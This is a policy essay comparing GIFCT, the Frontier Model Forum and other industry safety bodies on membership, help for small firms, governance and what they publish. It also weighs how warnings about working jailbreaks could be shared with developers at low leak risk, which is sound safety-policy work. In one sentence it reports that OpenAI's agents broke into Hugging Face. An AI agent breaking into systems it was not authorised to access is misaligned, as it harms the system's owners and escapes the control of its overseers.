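Anthropic could join GIFCT without connecting to its hash-sharing database, because an applicant can meet the technical criterion by describing its own automated tools or expressing interest in shared ones. GIFCT says the connected companies focus mainly on user-generated content, and a chatbot has no public feed where a propaganda video can spread. The database could still be somewhat useful to Anthropic, because people can give Claude pictures and documents, including an attacker's manifesto.

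A member still gets GIFCT's incident alerts, threat briefings and research without the database, along with help translating extremist slogans and slurs. If GIFCT circulates details of an attacker's online activity, an AI developer can check whether he used its model to plan the attack. Knowing what a slogan means may help a reviewer without specialist knowledge understand why a user wants a particular poem or logo. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) also describes a working group on the threats and opportunities of AI, one of three groups that brought together 178 people from 40 countries.

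### The safety-by-design commitments

In April 2024 a group of AI companies signed the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse, organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to build in safeguards while developing, releasing and maintaining their models. These included keeping CSAM out of training data, testing whether models could produce it and helping people tell generated images from photographs.

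The companies themselves are the source of most published evidence on whether they have kept these promises. Amazon says it scans its training data, blocks exploitative prompts, tests its products and puts invisible watermarks on images from its own models. It says it knows of no case in which its models have generated CSAM. Only the scanning has left a substantial record outside the company, in the reports to NCMEC. Those reports show that Amazon kept its promise to search the data, but a million of them were useless.

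Data cleaning appears to have become more common. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that far more companies had asked for help with it over the previous year, including some of the largest. Thorn supplies the tools, so it has an interest in reporting higher demand. His account also implies that many companies started well after the LAION-5B findings, and perhaps after the principles were signed.

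The Tech Coalition's annual survey covers similar topics for a wider group. Of the 57 members that answered in 2025, 49 said they did formal safety-by-design reviews, but only 25 said they used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The published results don't separate AI developers from other members, for which testing a model may be irrelevant.

A signatory can truthfully say it scans its training data without disclosing which hash list it uses, how strict its threshold is or how much of the data it checks. Outsiders could judge the promise better if every company published the number of items it scanned, flagged and confirmed. Amazon has now given exact figures for flagged and confirmed items, but only after NCMEC and the press questioned its reports.

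## How smaller firms are brought in

Amazon had the staff to correct a million bad reports, but a file-sharing service with five employees may have nobody whose job is safety. Shared bodies still need such services to take part, because a single site without safeguards can host a video that people link to from other sites, as they did after the Buffalo shooting.

### Where extremists post their files

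*GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) found that Islamist networks didn't seem to prefer file-sharing services with less capacity to moderate. They chose services they already knew, or ones with useful features such as end-to-end encryption and anonymous uploads. They also posted the same content to several services at once so that some copies would survive. These findings only partly support what people who work on online safety often assume, that abuse moves to the service with the weakest defences.

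Posting a video on every service may have much the same result as seeking out the one with the weakest moderation. If five companies receive the video and four remove it, people keep sharing the copy on the fifth, even though nobody chose that company for its poor moderation.

Far-right extremists used file-sharing services much less, mainly for historic Nazi material. Their activity peaked just after attacks, when they shared the attackers' own footage.

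Mellea and G. describe links to file-sharing services as exceptionally difficult to monitor, and people can hide a link's destination with a URL shortener. At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 19 members that ran social media services, but only five that offered file sharing or cloud storage and one that shortened URLs. Its members together reached more than five billion monthly users, but even a file host with very few regular users can keep a video available.

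Only GIFCT's members can read the full file-sharing study. The restriction may be justified if the study describes ways around moderation, but it leaves a small file host outside GIFCT with only the summary.

### What stops small firms

A firm that wants to match hashes needs an engineer to connect the software, a reviewer to check the matches and a lawyer to explain what it must report and how long it must keep the evidence. It also can't predict how much it will find. The company that turned on PhotoDNA had eight months' work after 90 minutes, and it could have avoided that work, at least for a while, by not scanning.

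Fear of exposure also discourages smaller firms from joining. Investors and journalists may learn from a firm's first transparency report that terrorists use its service, while a competitor that never searches for terrorist content has nothing to disclose. Membership can also cost money, and GIFCT began requiring dues in 2025.

### GIFCT's six criteria

To join GIFCT, a company needs:

- public rules that explicitly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity
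- a way to receive, review and act on users' reports and appeals
- a willingness to explore technical tools against such activity
- regular public transparency reports, with at least the overall number of removals
- a public commitment to human rights that refers to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights
- support for civil society groups that challenge extremism, for instance by consulting them about its policies.

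Only the third criterion concerns detection, and a company can meet it just by expressing interest. The others cover rules, appeals and openness, which makes sense for a database that leaves so much to each member's judgement. If a service had no appeals process, a user whose harmless video matched a listed one would have no way to get it restored.

For years GIFCT relied on Tech Against Terrorism to mentor applicants, but in 2025 it brought this work in-house as the Membership Advisory Program. After a company applies, the programme's staff identify which membership criteria it doesn't meet and help it meet them. They may draft policies, help with a first transparency report, or search the company's platform for terrorist content and alert the company to it. Once the company meets the criteria, it goes through a human rights review. GIFCT, its members and its Operating Board then confirm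 it as a member. The support is free and continues after the company joins.

During the programme's first year, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report. BSR, the human rights consultancy that assessed Lantern, helped with reviews of five companies, but GIFCT planned to do this work itself from 2026. Member support of all kinds cost GIFCT about $1.23 million in 2025, more than half of what it spent on programmes. Even well-designed criteria therefore need a good deal of paid help.

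### Who has joined

GIFCT had four members in 2017 and 19 in November 2022, according to GIFCT (2023). It had 33 at the end of 2024 and 39 a year later. A record seven joined in 2025, which GIFCT credits to the new programme.

Most of the seven weren't small, though. TikTok, Snap, Roblox, SoundCloud, GitHub and Anthropic all had substantial resources, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of GIFCT's founders. The clearest example of a small firm is 4D Hype, a new platform for news and information, which said it had quickly recognised the need to protect its community from extremists. The programme may also have helped small firms that hadn't yet finished the process, but the membership figures don't show any such help.

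Most of the 23 services that GIFCT names as connected or connecting to its hash database are large, such as Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and Dropbox. Small services can take part too, as the list includes JustPaste.it, a much smaller site for sharing text and pictures.

GIFCT's membership criteria probably exclude some of the services that most need help. GIFCT offers free development support to companies that fall short, which helps those that are willing and have someone to do the work. Its staff can write an appeals policy for a firm, for example, but they can't answer its appeals every week. The support can't help with a site whose owner wants to keep extremist content up, and admitting that site would be a mistake because the owner could use the database to find out which videos other companies recognise.

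GIFCT could admit more of the firms that want to join by letting them search the database without adding to it. An inexperienced reviewer at a small company then couldn't add a bad entry that other members would use. The firm would still need someone to check its matches.

### Tools that don't require membership

Child-safety organisations and software projects already offer several lighter routes.

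| Route | What a firm installs | Cost | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tech Coalition's Pathways | Nothing, since it provides guidance and expert advice | Free | Companies that aren't members, especially small ones |
| The IWF's Image Intercept | Software that checks images against the IWF's hash list | Free to firms that qualify | Small businesses and start-ups |
| Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner | An open-source matching system that the firm runs itself | Free software, but the firm pays for hosting and engineering | Platforms with some engineering staff |
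| ROOST's Coop and Osprey | An open-source queue for reviewers (Coop) and a system for spotting suspicious patterns of activity (Osprey) | Free software, with the same running costs | Platforms building their own moderation systems; Osprey came from Discord, and Bluesky uses it |

Pathways is the easiest to start with, but it doesn't detect anything. It suits a firm that doesn't yet know what the law requires or which tool to choose.

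Image Intercept, which the IWF launched in 2025 with funding from the British government, includes the software and the hash list. Unlike a GIFCT applicant, a firm that uses it doesn't have to publish a transparency report or consult civil society first. The IWF can ask for less because its own analysts decide what goes on the list and the firm only compares images against it.

Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which Meta released in 2022, gives a firm more control. It computes hashes of uploads, compares them with the lists the firm has loaded and passes any matches to the firm's other systems for action. But the software doesn't include the right to use anyone's list, so the firm still needs an agreement with an organisation such as NCMEC. ROOST's tools handle the steps around matching. Coop, for instance, can show a reviewer a flagged picture and help prepare a report to NCMEC.

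These tools remove much of the engineering work and the licence fees, but they don't provide the reviewer, who may be the largest cost for a firm with five employees.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has much stricter entry requirements. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Membership* page lists three kinds of requirement. An applicant must show it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It needs a record of safety work, including public guidelines for assessing risks and a review process that can delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support outside testing and research, take part in the FMF's activities, and help fund the FMF's safety work for at least three years.

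The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has broadened its definition of a frontier model. When the FMF started in 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Few companies could meet that definition at any one time. The FMF's *Our mission* page now requires only that a general-purpose model outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer that trails the leaders by less than a year could therefore qualify.

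The broader definition hasn't brought in many companies. The FMF's news list, last updated in February 2026, shows no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and its May 2026 brief names the same six companies. GIFCT's growth from four members to 39 isn't a fair comparison, because far fewer companies train leading AI models than run websites. But the cost and the required safety documents may also deter some developers that are capable enough to join, and others may not want to.

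### Who is left outside

Excluding a small AI developer is usually less dangerous than excluding a small website. A tiny site can host an execution video as well as YouTube can, but a weak model can't help someone build a weapon as well as a strong one, even if its safeguards fail completely. The findings on file sharing also suggest that people choose a service for what it offers as well as for its weak safeguards, so someone planning a serious cyberattack will probably care a great deal about the model's capability.

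Smaller developers improve their models too, so a weakness that hardly matters in this year's version may be serious in the next. Whether a developer gets a warning should depend mainly on what its model can do, and less on how many employees or customers it has.

Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. Someone with a copy may also be able to train the safeguards out of it, and then wouldn't need a jailbreak. A warning can still be useful to companies that host such models for others, because they can filter requests and answers on their own servers.

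Chinese laboratories are also outside the FMF. It would be awkward to include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in a channel that members use to detect copying, because Anthropic attributes such copying to them. They might still benefit from general safety guidance or reporting templates, and sharing those wouldn't reveal how American developers detect copying.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often doesn't need to join a shared safety body. If a jailbreak works on a tutoring chatbot, the company that sells the chatbot can't retrain the underlying model. It needs the model's developer to fix the problem, and perhaps to tell it to switch on a new filter in the meantime. The developer can do this without showing its customers the jailbreak. In return, the customers can report suspicious use that the developer wouldn't understand without knowing what the product is for.

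### New schemes for a wider group

The largest recent attempt to bring in other companies is the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported its launch on 27 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By October it had more than 100 members, including Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, Adobe, Dell and UiPath, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance and was then vetting hundreds more applicants.

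The alliance includes many companies that the FMF doesn't, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta aren't in the alliance. Hugging Face and the company whose agents attacked it therefore belong to different bodies. Microsoft belongs to both, but it couldn't freely pass on what it learns in the FMF, because the FMF's members have agreed to keep their exchanges confidential and limit how they use the information.

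At a conference in Prague, someone asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was only symbolic. He acknowledged that companies would wonder whether sharing was in their interest, and pointed to the number of participants. That number shows that joining is attractive, but not that rivals exchange anything sensitive. Weatherford also said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate about new laws, so some companies may have joined mainly to support open models.

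The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) *Progress Update* of February 2026 sets out a plan to try sharing warnings with other frontier developers. Developers could receive these warnings without joining the FMF, much as firms can get a hash list through Image Intercept without joining the IWF. The FMF also wants to share safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it said it was still working towards wider participation.

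The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might help smaller developers too, since it would support companies that test models before release. But ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes its main role as setting benchmarks for promises its three founders had already made. A small developer might find those benchmarks expensive to meet. A company of any size may also object to joining on principle. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

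### Why a warning is harder to spread than a hash

A company can use a hash to recognise a video, but nobody can get the video from the hash. If the company leaks the hash, an extremist might learn that the video is on the list and try to disguise it. With a working jailbreak, the information a developer needs to test its model is the same information an attacker needs to misuse it. If that information leaks, it could affect every model that shares the weakness, including those of developers that never received the warning.

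Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a warning within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 6% for six companies (the size of the FMF), 32% for 39 (the size of GIFCT), and 63% for 100. Small firms may have weaker security than large ones, which would make the wider group even riskier, although large firms may have more employees who can see the warning.

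The danger falls quickly if companies can fix the weakness. If all 100 did so within a month, and the warning was harmless afterwards, the chance of a harmful leak would be about 8%. But the danger lasts until the slowest company has fixed the weakness, and small firms are likely to be among the slowest.

A shared body could therefore send a dangerous warning first to the developers whose models could do the most harm, and to others once those developers have a fix. Security researchers often handle software flaws in a similar way, telling the manufacturer before the public. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is already cautious about what it publishes. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page says experts review all material on AI and cyber threats before publication, because the material could help attackers.

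### What an entry tier could share

An entry tier is a limited form of membership for firms that can't meet the full requirements or don't need everything the full members exchange. For AI, it might work like this:

| Information | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Reporting templates, definitions of harm and general safety advice | Anyone |
| A notice that a weakness exists, how serious it is and which kinds of model it affects | Entry-tier firms that the body has checked |
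| The results of tests on a firm's own model | That firm |
| A working attack that the main developers have already fixed | Entry-tier firms with a model it might affect |
| A working attack with no fix yet | Only the developers who need it to find a fix |

The shared body could give small developers much of the benefit of a jailbreak collection without giving them the collection, by running the attacks on their models and reporting which kinds succeeded and how often. It would need a copy of each model to test on its own computers, because a developer that hosted the test could read every attack in its records. Some developers wouldn't want to hand over a copy. Open-weight models, which are the hardest to fix after release, would be among the easiest to test because the body could download them.

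The developer would probably need a few examples of attacks to repair the weakness. The body could release only attacks that had worked on the developer's model, after checking that the developer had someone able to use them and a safe place to keep them. A developer without such a person would get more from a ready-made filter, just as a small website gets more from Image Intercept than from a file of three million hashes.

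An AI safety body should have much looser rules for contributing jailbreak reports than for receiving them. GIFCT has to be careful about who can add a hash because a bad entry may affect users on many platforms, while reading the list does comparatively little harm. With jailbreaks, the greater danger comes from letting people read them. A false report only wastes a tester's time, and a two-person company or a customer might send a real one. The body could accept reports from any of them, test each one itself, and tell the sender whether the jailbreak worked without sharing anyone else's reports.

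## How a shared body becomes independent of its founders

A body that decides which developers may see a working jailbreak has some power over its founders' competitors. Those competitors are more likely to trust it if the founders can't control it. GIFCT has been loosening its founders' control since 2019, but the founders still hold most of the votes on its board.

### From a joint project to a non-profit

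Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started GIFCT in 2017 and ran it themselves. It had no director of its own, and Facebook hosted the database. GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*, a retrospective on its origins, links the project to an unprecedented volume of terrorist content in the mid-2010s.

Outside pressure grew much stronger after the Christchurch attack, when New Zealand and France led a campaign for companies and governments to do more about terrorist content. In September 2019 the founders promised to make GIFCT independent, and it became a non-profit in 2020. Its first executive director was Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center. GIFCT also set up an Independent Advisory Committee of civil society groups, experts and governments, but the four founders kept every seat on the Operating Board.

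Some civil society groups that GIFCT hoped to involve chose not to join its committee. In July 2020 CDT (2020), an American digital rights organisation, published their letter to Rasmussen, in which they warned that GIFCT's growing role could threaten human rights. They also objected that governments and companies were using content moderation against terrorism without assessing its effects. Some still planned to join GIFCT's working groups and offer expertise there.

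GIFCT then commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess GIFCT's effects on human rights. GIFCT paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) drew on discussions with member companies and about 40 outside people and organisations. BSR published it in full in July 2021, and Rasmussen responded the same day, according to GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021).

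The assessment concluded that a board made up only of founders wasn't sustainable in the medium to long term. The board changed its bylaws in the summer of 2024, and in December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that members had elected Discord and Twitch to serve on the board for 2026. These were the first elected members, chosen about four and a half years after the recommendation.

### What BSR recommended and what GIFCT did

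This table compares the assessment's main governance recommendations with GIFCT's *Governance* page, its annual reports, and its *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), which set out the advisory committee's role.

| Recommendation in 2021 | What GIFCT has done | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| The committee makes formal recommendations, the board replies, and GIFCT publishes the exchange | The board must reply; GIFCT links to two committee reports and one reply | Mostly |
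| The committee publishes an annual statement on GIFCT's work | GIFCT links to its reports for 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| GIFCT publishes minutes of board and committee meetings | The two bodies send each other summaries, with no duty to publish them | Not in the rules |
| GIFCT reviews, after two years, whether to give civil society and experts half the board's votes | Members can elect up to two more companies | Only in part |
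| Members publish how they use the hash database | The membership criteria ask only for general removal figures | No |
| GIFCT considers a wider range of governments for the committee | Governments must still belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that supports human rights online | No |

The fourth recommendation matters most for independence. GIFCT presents the 2025 election as following BSR's advice to expand the board beyond the founders. But Allison-Hope and colleagues mainly wanted GIFCT to consider a board split equally between companies and outsiders, and mentioned adding more companies as a further option. They use "multi-stakeholder initiative" only for a body in which no single group has a majority of votes. GIFCT still doesn't meet that definition, because companies have all the votes.

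BSR's later work for GIFCT doesn't undermine its 2021 criticism, but someone else should probably judge how well GIFCT has responded to it.

### Who appoints and who decides

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats on GIFCT's board because they founded it. The two elected members serve for a year and must win the support of other companies. If the board decides by simple majority, the three founders can outvote the elected members whenever they agree. The founders have also taken turns as chair, with Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

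Discord and Twitch bring experience from outside the founding group, but neither is a small firm, and Amazon owns Twitch. The board's votes can have immediate effects because the board approves the type of incident alert that opens the database to an attacker's footage.

The advisory committee can't overrule the board. Its chair attends board meetings but can't vote. Committee members elect the chair, but the board writes the job description and endorses the choice. The board also endorses new committee members, and can ask the vice-chair to take over if the chair breaks the rules.

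GIFCT pays the committee's chair as a contractor and employs the committee's secretariat. Paying the chair makes sense because otherwise only people with a generous employer could do the job. But it also means the person who leads the annual assessment of GIFCT depends on GIFCT for some income. To limit such conflicts among the other members, the rules normally bar them from seeking GIFCT funding and require them to step aside from decisions that affect their finances.

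The committee may also have too many government members under its own rules. At least 60% of its members must come from outside government, but GIFCT lists ten members from civil society, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies, so only 56% meet that requirement. Counting the chair separately would raise this only to 58%. A vacancy or an outdated list could explain the gap. All six governments are Western, a lack of diversity that BSR criticised in 2021.

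The committee does have some influence, since GIFCT says its advice contributed to the decision to expand the board. But the chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in his letter for 2025 that the committee unanimously wanted "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board, which suggests it was not fully satisfied with the relationship.

BSR also heard concerns that governments might use GIFCT to push companies into removing too much content. Rasmussen, who led GIFCT, came from American counterterrorism, and GIFCT (2022) reported that he had been called back to government service. His close links with the US government help to explain why some civil society groups were wary, though they aren't evidence that it influenced GIFCT's decisions.

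### Who pays

The board provides GIFCT's operating budget, according to its annual report for 2025. These are GIFCT's published totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $3,207,500 | $3,760,921 |
| Expenses | $3,305,731 | $3,239,223 |
| Difference | –$98,231 | +$521,698 |

At the end of 2021, GIFCT began suggesting contributions based on each company's revenue. Giving was still voluntary for ordinary members in 2024, while the "leadership level" started at $750,000. GIFCT doesn't publish what each company paid, but if Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each gave at least $750,000 that year, they supplied 70% or more of the year's contributions.

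In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory to make its finances more sustainable and equitable. Contributions rose by 17%, but the dues may not account for the whole increase, because the 2025 total includes "external" contributions, whereas GIFCT described the 2024 figure as coming from members.

Compulsory dues make GIFCT less dependent on its founders' goodwill, but a founder that pays much more than anyone else can still pressure it by threatening to leave. If that founder left, GIFCT could probably keep running its most important services, the database and incident response. It spent only $215,588 on them in 2025, though some of the staff time behind them may appear elsewhere in the accounts. The research network, events and help for small firms would be harder to maintain.

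### X's departure

In September 2024, according to BusinessWorld, The Sunday Times reported concern within GIFCT about X's role on the board. The Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, had found that propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were easiest to find on X, where its researchers found some within ten minutes. BusinessWorld's account is second-hand, and a quick search can't measure how much of this material X was removing.

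GIFCT's 2024 annual report, published in 2025, listed only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members. GIFCT said X left in 2025 to focus on internal safety work and has not connected the departure with the complaints.

The dispute illustrates a problem with permanent seats. Ordinary members can vote out an elected company after a year, but not a founder. BSR had recommended a process for expelling companies that didn't keep their commitments or moving them to a lower membership tier. Even with such a process, the other founders might hesitate to use it against a large platform whose data and cooperation they want.

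GIFCT's 2025 accounts show that its income didn't collapse when X left. It's unclear whether GIFCT lost much money, because X may already have been paying little. Losing X's cooperation could be more serious, since GIFCT can't make up for a large platform's absence by charging other members more.

### Whether companies should control the tool

Some people BSR interviewed thought GIFCT should remain primarily "by industry, for industry". GIFCT calls itself a "tech-led" organisation. The companies pay for the database, supply the hashes and employ the people who review matches. If outsiders could change how it worked, a company might stop contributing, and GIFCT has no legal power to make it continue.

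Others opposed outside board members because they feared that companies would "capture" civil society representatives on the board. They thought a stronger advisory committee would give civil society a more independent voice. Supporters of a mixed board replied that people would be more committed to GIFCT if they had a real share in its decisions. According to Allison-Hope and colleagues, opinions differed within each group as well as between companies and civil society.

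The argument for company control is persuasive for technical changes that members have to build into their own systems, but much weaker for decisions in which the companies have interests of their own, such as admitting a competitor or handling a complaint against a founder. Outside directors could vote on those decisions without telling any company how to moderate its users' posts.

GIFCT's founders already take part in another body where companies can be outvoted. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on free expression and privacy, has a board with 12 seats for companies and 13 for civil society, academics and investors, plus an independent chair and vice-chair. Employees of Meta, Google and Microsoft sit on it, according to GNI's *Board of Directors*. The comparison is imperfect because GNI doesn't run a database that plugs into its members' products, but it makes it harder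 to argue that these companies would never accept such an arrangement.

### Four other bodies

| | Who appoints the leaders? | Who pays? | Who decides? | Can a company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Founders hold three board seats and members elect up to two | Members, with some outside money | The board, though each member moderates its own service | Yes |
| NCMEC | Its own board | Federal grants and donations, including from industry | NCMEC, within limits set by Congress | Not from the duty to report |
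| Tech Coalition | Member companies | Member companies | A board of senior staff from members | Yes |
| IWF | A board with a majority of independent trustees | Mainly member companies | The IWF's analysts decide what goes on its list | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Yes, but members commit to three years' funding |

NCMEC is the least dependent on companies' consent, because services must keep reporting to it even if it criticises them. But it depends heavily on the government for its money and legal role, and one court has treated it as part of the government. An AI body with a similar role might gain independence from developers, but courts might then treat it the same way.

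The Tech Coalition does not claim to be independent of the industry. Independence matters less for a body that mainly offers training, templates and a channel between companies than for one that judges its members. Lantern's participants still had BSR assess the programme from outside, so an industry association can invite scrutiny without giving up control.

The IWF separates funding from judgement better than the others, since companies supply most of its money but its own analysts decide what goes on the list. An AI body's decisions would be more debatable, and a company that disliked the results could threaten to withdraw its funding. That threat would be less effective if members committed to their fees several years ahead.

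### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF started with some of the independence that GIFCT took three years to acquire. It describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit. Its founders hired Meserole from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, as executive director within three months of announcing the FMF. It has its own staff, so employees of one member don't have to run an exchange that their competitors also use.

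The FMF is still much closer to the Tech Coalition than to the IWF. The companies that exchange information through it also fund and govern it. Meserole and his staff can organise the work and propose rules, but they answer to those companies. When the founders announced the FMF, they promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, but advice alone would leave the companies in control, as it does at GIFCT.

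The FMF's small membership makes it more vulnerable to a departure. Losing one of the six companies would remove a source of warnings and, if all six paid equal fees, about 17% of its income. The three-year funding commitment reduces the financial risk, but a company could keep paying and stop sharing anything useful.

Outside directors wouldn't need access to the FMF's jailbreaks to vote on who may join, how the FMF spends its money or what happens when a member misuses a warning. Restricting the dangerous details to technical staff would answer the main security objection to a mixed board.

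### What founders could agree at the start

GIFCT became a separate organisation only after the Christchurch attacks and the government pressure that followed. It introduced elected seats after recommendations from BSR and its advisory committee, and its duty to answer the committee's advice also follows a BSR recommendation. GIFCT made dues compulsory mainly for financial reasons, so outside pressure doesn't explain every improvement.

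A new AI body could adopt all of these arrangements in its founding documents. It could employ its own staff, hold the shared data itself and charge members fees based on their revenue from the first year. It could also give outside directors votes immediately, which GIFCT has never done. The founders would have less control, but they would know the terms before they joined and wouldn't have to give up board seats later.

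Elections are harder to arrange on the first day, because a body with three or four members has almost nobody to elect besides its founders. The founders could instead agree that once the body reaches a certain size, such as 12 members, all company seats will be elected and no founder will have a permanent seat. Companies that joined early would then know when they would get a vote.

The founding agreement should also cover departures. It could require a company that leaves to pay its fees until the end of the year, delete warnings about individuals and name someone to answer questions about the information it shared.

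These choices are most pressing for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. GIFCT's members can ignore a hash they disagree with, but a small developer may find it much harder to ignore a standard that its customers or insurers expect it to meet. If SAFA's three founders also control its board, they will set standards for their competitors.

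## What the bodies publish and who can check it

Outside directors can't hold a shared body to account unless they can find out how well it works. Nor can users, researchers or legislators. The older bodies publish a great deal, but much of it only shows how busy they are. Their evidence falls into four kinds:

- activity, such as the number of hashes, members or meetings
- use, meaning what companies matched and what they did about it
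- accuracy, including wrong entries and successful appeals
- effect, meaning less abuse or faster removal than there would have been without the body.

The table gives figures for 2025 unless it states another year. NCMEC's accuracy figure comes from an audit by Concentrix (2024). The IWF's hash total comes from its *All-time hash data*, and its last two entries come from its *Inspection Report 2022* (2022).

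| | Activity | Use | Accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | About 2.4 million hashes; 39 members | No total for matches or removals | Feedback on about 2% of hashes | No figure |
| NCMEC | 21.3 million reports; 12.1 million hashes shared with 78 companies | More than 172,000 notices to companies; no total for matches | 59 exceptions among 538,922 files (2023) | Average removal time of 2.6 days, with nothing to compare it with |
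| Tech Coalition | 60 members; 983,602 signals shared through Lantern | Action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content | No error rate | Says harmful searches fell, but gives no figure |
| IWF | 3,224,085 hashes | No total for companies' matches among its headline figures | Internal checkers questioned 8–10% of decisions (2022) | Britain's share of known CSAM fell from 18% (1996) to 0.15% (2021) |

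### Activity and use

Activity is easiest to count, but the counts are little evidence of results. The Tech Coalition reports that its members completed 317 "mileposts" in 2025, up from 122 the year before. A milepost is an improvement to how a company prevents, detects or responds to abuse. The total comes from a survey that members fill in themselves, and it can show that more companies have a classifier, but not what the classifiers caught. NCMEC's *Data Insights* gives a similar warning about its report totals.

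Evidence of how the hashes are used is less complete. GIFCT publishes no total for matches or for removals caused by shared hashes. A member could count these removals separately, but no public collection of such counts appears to exist. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the number of hashes Google has given NCMEC and the number of web addresses it has removed from its search results, but the second figure combines automated and manual removals, so it doesn't show how many removals shared hashes caused.

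NCMEC doesn't publish how many uploads its hash list has caught either. It does publish one list of notices that led companies to remove material and another of notices that didn't. Few bodies publish a record of their failures like the second list.

Lantern has the fullest figures on use, although only 26 companies supplied them. The Tech Coalition can't yet separate new discoveries from signals that confirmed what a company already knew, but it plans to collect that information. The figures also contain small inconsistencies. One report gives both 31,504 and 31,485 as the number of accounts, and the web page for the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* swaps the totals for content and web addresses. The web page is probably wrong, since both full reports give the same totals, but outsiders have no underlying data to check.

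In a trial with banks and payment companies, six organisations shared 1,935 signals, which supported 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals. Most of the other published totals don't let a reader compare what was shared with what resulted.

### Effect

To measure its effect, a body needs to know what would have happened without it. NCMEC gives an average removal time of 2.6 days, but no figure for similar material whose host received no notice. INHOPE's *Annual Report* says that a local hotline cuts removal times from "up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days". These are extremes, not averages, and countries with a hotline may also have more cooperative hosting companies.

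INHOPE also says that the number of records its hotlines exchanged rose by more than 450% in 2025. Readers can check this only because INHOPE published both totals beside the claim, 1,055,210 and 4,781,125, which give an increase of about 353%. INHOPE seems to have mistaken 4.5 times as many records for a 450% increase.

The most impressive figure of this kind is the 120-fold fall in the share of known CSAM hosted in Britain. The IWF's inspectors attributed the fall partly to better enforcement in Britain, but acknowledged that the total amount of material had probably grown. If the worldwide total had also grown 120-fold, the amount hosted in Britain wouldn't have changed. Some of the material may also have moved abroad.

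Google changed the warnings it shows people who search for CSAM after the Tech Coalition funded research on them at the University of Kent. The Tech Coalition says the changes led to "measurable reductions in harmful search behavior" but doesn't give the measurement. The omission is frustrating because Google could test a warning by showing two versions to different users and comparing what they searched for next, which is much easier than it would be for GIFCT to test a hash database.

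### Why outsiders can't easily check

A researcher who downloaded a sample of CSAM to check a hash list would usually be committing a crime. Some countries also restrict possession of terrorist manuals and propaganda, and even lawful copies are dangerous if they leak. Checkers therefore have to work somewhere secure and be able to cope with what they see.

The material needed for a check has often been deleted, as with GIFCT hashes whose original files members no longer have. Lantern's participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, for reasons that could include expiry or a breach of the sharing rules. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, so nobody can later work out how many were mistakes. Only 453 of the deleted signals concerned account information, but those are the ones where an error could have led to someone losing an account.

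The shared body may also not know what members did after a match. One company might remove the video, another might leave it up as news, and a third might never look at it. GIFCT can't count these decisions unless members report them, and companies' own reports vary widely in quality. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what companies disclose about child exploitation, found that about half released meaningful and reasonably accurate data, while the rest disclosed nothing or published data with severe problems.

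### The "content cartel" criticism

evelyn douek argues in her essay on content cartels that cooperation can spread one company's mistake to every platform that relies on it, while making it hard to tell who is responsible. The company that added the entry can say it removed nothing from anyone else's service, and the company that removed the post can say the entry came from a shared list. The shared body can say it made neither decision. The usual reply is that members keep their own rules and decide for themselves what to do with a match. That is a good answer if someone actually looks at the match, and a poor one if a busy company blocks everything on the list. Which of these happens more often is a factual question, and members could go a long way towards settling it by publishing the share of matches that a person reviewed before the company acted.

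### Audits and inspections

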